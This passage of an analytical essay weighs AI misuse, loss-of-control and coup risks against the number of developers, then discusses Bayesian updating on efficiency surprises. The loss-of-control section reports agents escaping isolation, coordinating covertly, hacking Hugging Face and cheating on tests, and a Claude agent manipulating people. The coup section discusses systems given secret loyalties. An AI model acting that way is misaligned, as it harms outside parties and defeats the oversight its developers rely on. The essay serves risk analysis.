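The case for adaptation also depends on governments carrying it out. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay in reply to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which supported restricting what AI companies may release. They concede that adaptation needs many agencies, companies and legislatures to cooperate, and that the US federal government is not good at this. Restrictions on a few companies look attractive partly because the president can impose them alone.

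Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if keeping AI out of the wrong hands is the main defence, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it. An unexpected efficiency gain is therefore most dangerous in a society that has relied on keeping the capability rare. It does less damage if hospitals have patched their software and DNA suppliers screen their orders.

### Losing control of a system

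Loss of control may depend less on the number of developers. A system has to be very capable to escape human control for good, and the developers with the most compute will probably build such a system first. If the first such system could disempower everybody, the number of rivals six months behind wouldn't matter, because they would never finish theirs. The risk would depend mainly on how careful the leading developer was, which is a reason to worry about Atlas's cluster at least as much as Thrift's method.

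Rivals can make the leader less careful, though. Atlas might spend a year testing a dangerous system if its nearest competitor is two years behind, but probably not if five competitors are a month behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which teams can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, especially when willingness to take risks matters more than skill. A method that everybody learns lets more teams compete. A larger cluster may shut some of them out, but it may also provoke rivals to build their own.

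Followers also matter if the leader keeps control of its system. Each later reaches the same dangerous level and has its own chance of losing control, so the formula for independent risks applies again. By then, the leader's stronger systems might be able to contain whatever escapes, but Toner is much less hopeful about adaptation here than about adaptation to misuse. Society has long experience with people misusing new tools, but none with machines more capable than humans.

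The closest thing to evidence is a series of incidents in 2026. The most serious known incident involved OpenAI, one of the largest developers, which describes it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of several models with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. Without being told to, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

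The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests. Of the 898 tasks, the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Some agents kept going after they had the right answer, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. At least one agent recognised that its actions were arguably unauthorised.

A company with some of the best-paid safety staff in the world can still lose track of its own systems. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four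 days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

Other incidents that summer involved Anthropic's models. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during cyber tests that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. The think tank asks whether the leading laboratories have crossed a shared capability threshold. If they have, their failures have a common cause, and their risks are not independent.

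These cases don't establish that small developers are safer. The largest companies have the most capable agents and give them unusually hard tasks, sometimes with reduced safeguards. They also have people monitoring their agents, whereas a start-up whose agent broke into another company's computers might never find out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but METR began the list for a report on frontier risk, and a list of known incidents can't show how often unmonitored agents misbehave. Comparing large and small developers would require knowing how many agents each runs, for how long and on what tasks.

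Even the record for large companies is incomplete. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes two incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light only later. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the first message on the improvised board dates from 12 May, before that period.

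OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If that happens, the number of developers will matter more than it did in July, because any of them could make the same mistakes, and many would have fewer people to notice them.

Concentration did make it easier to respond. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day a security alert flagged unusual activity. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs. It said in September that it had kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI could cut off access to the model because it was for internal use only. If OpenAI had published the weights, or if fifty companies had trained something similar, no single company's decision would have been enough to contain the risk.

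But the company whose safeguards had failed also decided for itself to pause and when to start again. The episode is good evidence that a developer can stop quickly when it wants to, though much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year or while a rival was about to overtake it.

### Seizing power

Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection.

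A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would become dangerous once the army used them. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A few people could also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

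On this argument, concentrated compute is the danger. The owner of the largest cluster can run more AI workers than anyone else, and if nobody outside has comparable systems, a plot is harder to detect or resist. Spreading compute more widely offers some protection, because a would-be dictator then has to contend with capable systems that others control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent parties to have access to the capabilities that matter most for a coup, and they want outsiders to check AI systems for secret loyalties.

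Efficiency gains don't provide this protection reliably. As in the overhang example, a shared method that lets everyone run more copies still leaves Atlas with ten times as many as Thrift. A capable model on a gaming computer also wouldn't do much against an army that no longer needs soldiers. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies are better placed to resist a coup, and governments could give them access to the best systems without increasing the number of developers. A secret method could be worse than a large cluster, because its owner would have a capability that nobody else had and wouldn't need new buildings that could make outsiders suspicious.

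Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers can't avoid this conflict. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched developers might help to contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power. Making AI widely available spreads power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They cautiously favour wide availability and want governments to be ready to change course.

The disagreement depends partly on whether developers' misuse risks are independent or share a common cause. With the invented figures from the first table, going from five developers to fifty adds about 4.4 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophic misuse if the risks are fully independent. Leaving loss of control aside, having more developers would then make the world safer only if it cut the annual risk of a seizure of power by more than 4.4 points, which is impossible if that risk is only 1% to begin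 with. If nine tenths of the misuse risk has a common cause, the increase is only about 0.45 points, and halving a 1% risk of a seizure of power would outweigh it.

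## How far a surprise should move a risk estimate

Someone who accepts all five premises still has to decide whether an efficiency surprise should raise their estimate of catastrophic risk by half a percentage point or double it. Probability theory limits how far a given surprise can move the estimate, though it can't determine the estimate itself. Forecasters often overlook these limits.

### Likelihood ratios and expected evidence

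A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Take the claim that an AI catastrophe will happen by a fixed date, such as 2050. Suppose an efficiency surprise next year has a probability of 30% if that claim is true and 18.9% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 30/18.9, or 1.59.

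A forecaster multiplies the current odds of catastrophe by the ratio. An estimate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 1.59 gives odds of 1.59 to 9, which is a probability of 15%. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, however dramatic the event was. For example, a spectacular product launch has a ratio of 1 if it is equally likely with or without a catastrophe ahead.

These updates have to balance. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the forecaster might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its probability:

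P(catastrophe) = Σ P(outcome) × P(catastrophe | outcome),

where the sum runs over everything that might happen next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in an essay called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example is Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches and noticed that whatever they said or did, their accusers took it as proof of guilt.

Someone could find a reason to raise their estimate of AI risk whatever happens. They might see a cheap new model as dangerous because the capability will spread, an expensive one because power is concentrating, and a quiet year because the companies must be hiding something. Any one of these could be a good reason to raise the estimate, but they can't all be, because if every possible outcome would raise it, it should already be higher.

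Philosophers debate a closely related rule, the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It says, roughly, that someone who knows they will hold a certain estimate tomorrow should hold it today. The rule has exceptions. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a puzzle about a traveller who reaches Shangri La by the mountain path and knows it. In the usual version, travellers who come by sea enter with false memories of the mountains, so once inside she can no longer trust her memory. She should expect to become less certain that she came by the mountain path, even though she will learn nothing that counts against it.

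A frightening demonstration might make an AI forecaster panic. A forecaster who foresees this shouldn't adopt the panicked estimate in advance, because the averaging rule applies only to estimates that the forecaster expects to reach by reasoning well.

### A worked update

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% today. For simplicity, next year will bring exactly one of three outcomes: no surprise, an efficiency surprise or a compute surprise. The forecaster thinks either surprise would bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and that an efficiency surprise would also spread them and weaken oversight.

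| Next year brings | Probability | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surprise | 60% | 8% | 0.78 |
| An efficiency surprise | 20% | 15% | 1.59 |
| A compute surprise | 20% | 11% | 1.11 |

The weighted average is 0.6 × 8% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.2 × 11% = 10%, as it must be.

The likelihood ratios follow from the other two columns. Of 1,000 imagined futures, 100 end in catastrophe. An efficiency surprise happens in 200, and 15% of those, or 30, end in catastrophe. The surprise therefore happens in 30 of the 100 catastrophic futures (30%) and 170 of the other 900 (18.9%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.59. A compute surprise happens in 22 of the 100 and 178 of the 900, which gives a ratio of 1.11.

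A small chance of a large rise in the risk estimate has to balance a large chance of a small fall, as the LessWrong reference entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains in general terms. In the table, a 20% chance of gaining five points and a 20% chance of gaining one offset a 60% chance of losing two.

The forecaster will often know that capability has jumped but not why. If efficiency and larger compute are equally likely explanations, the estimate becomes 13%, halfway between 11% for compute and 15% for efficiency. If the forecaster then finds evidence that makes efficiency 70% likely, the estimate becomes 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 11% = 13.8%.

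The evidence about the source adds less than one point, and even certainty about it would add only two. Learning that a surprise of some kind has happened matters much more, since it makes the difference between an estimate of 8% and one of 13%. Because efficiency and compute are hard to tell apart, a forecaster with these numbers should usually expect to end up close to 13%.

### Why coherence doesn't settle the dispute

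A second forecaster fears the concentration of power more than the spread of capability, and puts the risk at 11% after an efficiency surprise and 15% after a compute surprise. The weighted average is still 10%, and the likelihood ratios swap. Both forecasters follow the rules of probability and start with the same estimate, but they will react in opposite ways to the same news.

Swapping the two figures leaves the average unchanged only because the two surprises are equally likely. If the efficiency surprise had a 25% probability and the compute surprise 15%, the first forecaster's average would be 10.2% and the second's 9.8%, so each would have to adjust something.

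An efficiency surprise could even lower the estimate. A forecaster could coherently expect 9% after an efficiency surprise, 17% after a compute surprise and 8% after neither. Someone who thinks cheap, widely available AI is the best protection against a dictator might hold these estimates. Readers can judge whether that person is wrong only by weighing the arguments about spread, oversight, abruptness and the number of developers.

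Coherence rules out some large updates. If the risk estimate is 10% and an efficiency surprise has a probability of 20%, the surprise can't raise the estimate above 50%, because at 50% the futures with the surprise would already account for the entire original 10%. A surprise with a probability of 50% can't raise it above 20%. Anyone who thinks a fairly likely development would make catastrophe almost certain should therefore already have a high risk estimate.

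### What counts as news

Only the unexpected part of an efficiency gain should raise a risk estimate. A forecaster who was certain that efficiency would improve threefold learns nothing from a threefold improvement. If it improves sixfold, the surprise is a factor of two. Someone who expected a tenfold gain, which is Ho's central guess, should see sixfold as slower progress than expected and may lower their estimate.

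Few forecasters are certain of a single rate. The forecaster in the table thought a surprise was possible, so a year without one is also evidence, and the estimate falls from 10% to 8%. If the forecaster learns only that there was no efficiency surprise, the estimate falls to 8.75%, because a compute surprise is still possible. People are much less likely to make these small downward revisions than upward ones, because nobody announces that a breakthrough failed to happen.

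AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reminds readers that the group had promised to revise its forecasts in both directions. That quarter, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such a move is not a sign of error, even if several happen in a row, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should revise the forecast now.

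On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. With about ten months still to go, she judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Because she had written them down, she could tell that progress was faster than she had forecast. But she couldn't tell from the lengths of the tasks that the models completed whether the extra progress came from efficiency or compute.

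The other common mistake is to count one effect twice. The first forecaster's estimate is seven points higher after an efficiency surprise than after a quiet year. Perhaps three of those points reflect earlier arrival, which a compute surprise also brings, and four reflect spread, weaker oversight and more abrupt progress. Six months later, a developer trains a dangerous model below a legal compute threshold. The forecaster would count weaker oversight twice by raising the estimate from 15% to 19% in response, because the 15% estimate already included it.

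An outcome can move the estimate only to the extent that the forecaster was still uncertain about it. Suppose that after the efficiency surprise, the forecaster put the risk at 15%, thought the threshold was 80% likely to fail, and would have lowered the estimate to 11% if it held. Failure must then raise the estimate by one percentage point, to 16%, because 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 11% = 15%.

Two reports of the same advance can cause the same error. Suppose a company releases a cheap model in March, then uses the same method to cut its prices in April. Multiplying the odds by 1.59 for each event gives 22%, while multiplying once gives 15%. The price cut should count only to the extent that it shows something new, such as that the method also works well at scale.

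Bringing a capability forward from 2036 to 2034 can greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2035. It raises the chance of a catastrophe ever happening only if the two lost years would have made the world safer. A forecaster who confuses these two probabilities may raise an estimate of the second because of a change in timing that doesn't affect it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best historical case is an earlier forecast by Cotra, because she stated her assumptions about compute and efficiency separately. She published it in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. In it, she predicted when developers would be able to afford the compute for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

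Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She based several guesses on biology, hence the name "biological anchors". One used the amount of computation in a human brain, and another used the computation of all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then forecast spending on the largest training run, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and calculated when the product of the three would reach the requirement. Her best guess was a probability of about 46% that this would happen by 2050.

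In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander checks Cotra's forecast against figures that Epoch AI has collected since. He finds that she was close on spending and the price of compute, though she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her main error was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year (1.3×), when the later figure was 200% (3×).

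Alexander compares expected growth in effective compute from all sources, 3.6× a year, with actual growth of 10.7× a year. The actual annual growth factor was about three times the forecast. Efficiency accounts for a factor of 2.3 of this difference, or roughly three quarters on a logarithmic scale. Over five years that compounds to about 65, so efficiency gains by 2025 were about 65 times larger than someone relying on Cotra's assumption in 2020 would have expected. They would not have surprised someone who had assumed efficiency growth of 3× a year.

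Cotra's figure came mainly from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure the improvement. She warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her adjustment made the forecast less accurate, but most of the error was already in Hernandez and Brown's figure.

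### How much the efficiency error explains

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* updates a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and efficiency moved that date only to late 2034. Alexander, however, says that this recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, which would mean that the wrong growth rates explain almost all of the error.

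The efficiency error was large, but correcting it explains only part of the shift in the forecast. The rest came from a lower estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation. Crox cut this estimate from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations because Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox calls this change the more debatable of the two.

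The estimate of 3× a year is also disputed. If Whitfill's correction applied in full, efficiency would have improved by only about 13% a year, and Cotra's forecast of 30% would have been too high. Holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, as in Forethought's reading of the MIT results, gives 1.9× a year. That is still faster than Cotra forecast, but by much less than 3× is, and the difference between 1.9× and 3× would be partly due to larger clusters.

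*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes much of the recent acceleration to inference compute, which was not one of Cotra's inputs. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replies that heavy inference gave a large but limited boost, because it soon costs more than hiring people. Even so, a forecast that includes only training compute and efficiency would wrongly attribute this surprise to one of them.

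Cotra's revision of her AI timelines shows that an estimate can move for reasons unrelated to efficiency or larger compute. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she brought her median date for transformative AI forward from 2050 to 2040. Her most important reason was that AI might transform the world as soon as it could automate most AI research, which should take a smaller model than automating all of science. She also mentioned that benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. One commenter objected that the most striking gains, on the tests MATH and MMLU, came from fairly simple techniques and massive compute.

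### The same years under a different forecast

Whether progress counts as an efficiency surprise depends on whose forecast it beat. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, about some of the quantities in Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their answers with Cotra's.

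| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 months |

The superforecasters forecast efficiency better than Cotra did and spending much worse, though the efficiency comparison is loose because they answered a question about image recognition. With their median answers as inputs, Cotra's model gives a date of around 2090 instead of 2050. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025 and cost more than ten times what the superforecasters had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost. The boom was therefore in large part a compute surprise to someone who shared their view, but mostly an efficiency surprise to someone who shared Cotra's.

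Readers can't tell from either set of figures alone how far a risk estimate should have moved, because they also need to know how likely the forecaster thought each surprise was. Alexander quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If she had given efficiency growth of 3× a year a probability of, say, 15%, readers could have worked out in advance what that rate would imply. The model also forecast only dates, so it covers earlier arrival but not spread, oversight or abruptness.

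### Observations that would separate the two sources

After a surprise of unknown source, the forecaster in the worked example is at 13% and gives efficiency and compute even odds. Suppose a small developer matches the new capability within six months. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening after an efficiency surprise and a 25% chance after a compute surprise. The ratio is 2.4, which raises the probability of efficiency to about 70% and the estimate of catastrophe to 13.8%. (This treats the replication only as a clue to the source. It is also an example of the spread that the forecaster fears, so an estimate that allowed for both fast and slow spread should rise further.)

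Disclosed training compute would usually be a stronger clue, because a figure that matched the forecast would rule out a bigger training run. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. A disclosure is useful only if it covers post-training, any teacher model and the inference compute used to get the published test scores.

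Replication by small developers is easier to observe from outside, but some of it happens every year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher expects the compute needed to match a given model to fall by about 20× a year. At that rate, a follower should be able to match a new model with a tenth of the compute after about nine months. Someone who accepts this forecast shouldn't be surprised by replication on that schedule, but should be surprised if it took two months or hadn't happened after two years.

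How a follower matched the surprising result also matters. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and, Epoch AI presumes, at a fraction of the development cost. This is ambiguous evidence of an efficiency gain, because distillation could have produced a similar result even if the original surprise had come entirely from compute. The evidence would be much better if a small developer reproduced the result from scratch, using a published recipe and no teacher model.

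Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates an annual gain of 2× to 5× from this comparison. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about 4× a year at fixed compute, from a very small sample. These comparisons come closest to measuring how much a developer gains without expanding its cluster, which is the the quantity needed for the argument about spread. A jump in this figure from 4× to 20× would be a real efficiency surprise for small developers, even if the frontier advanced no faster than expected.

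A slowdown in compute spending would test, on a larger scale, how much efficiency depends on compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms depend on compute, so the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they expect AI to reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the current trend continued. If compute growth slows and time horizons keep doubling at the old rate, efficiency depends less on compute than they think. If both slow together, some of what looked like efficiency probably came from larger clusters.

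The lag of open-weight models takes the longest to measure. As in the example of Atlas and its follower, a larger cluster should lengthen the lag and a shared method shouldn't. If Epoch AI's figure for the lag grew from four months to eight in the year after a surprise, a forecaster couldn't tell from that alone whether the cause was more chips, a secret method or a decision by companies to stop publishing their best models. But the forecaster doesn't need to know the cause to adjust the part of the estimate that concerns spread, because in each case fewer people have the new capability than if it had come from a widely shared method.
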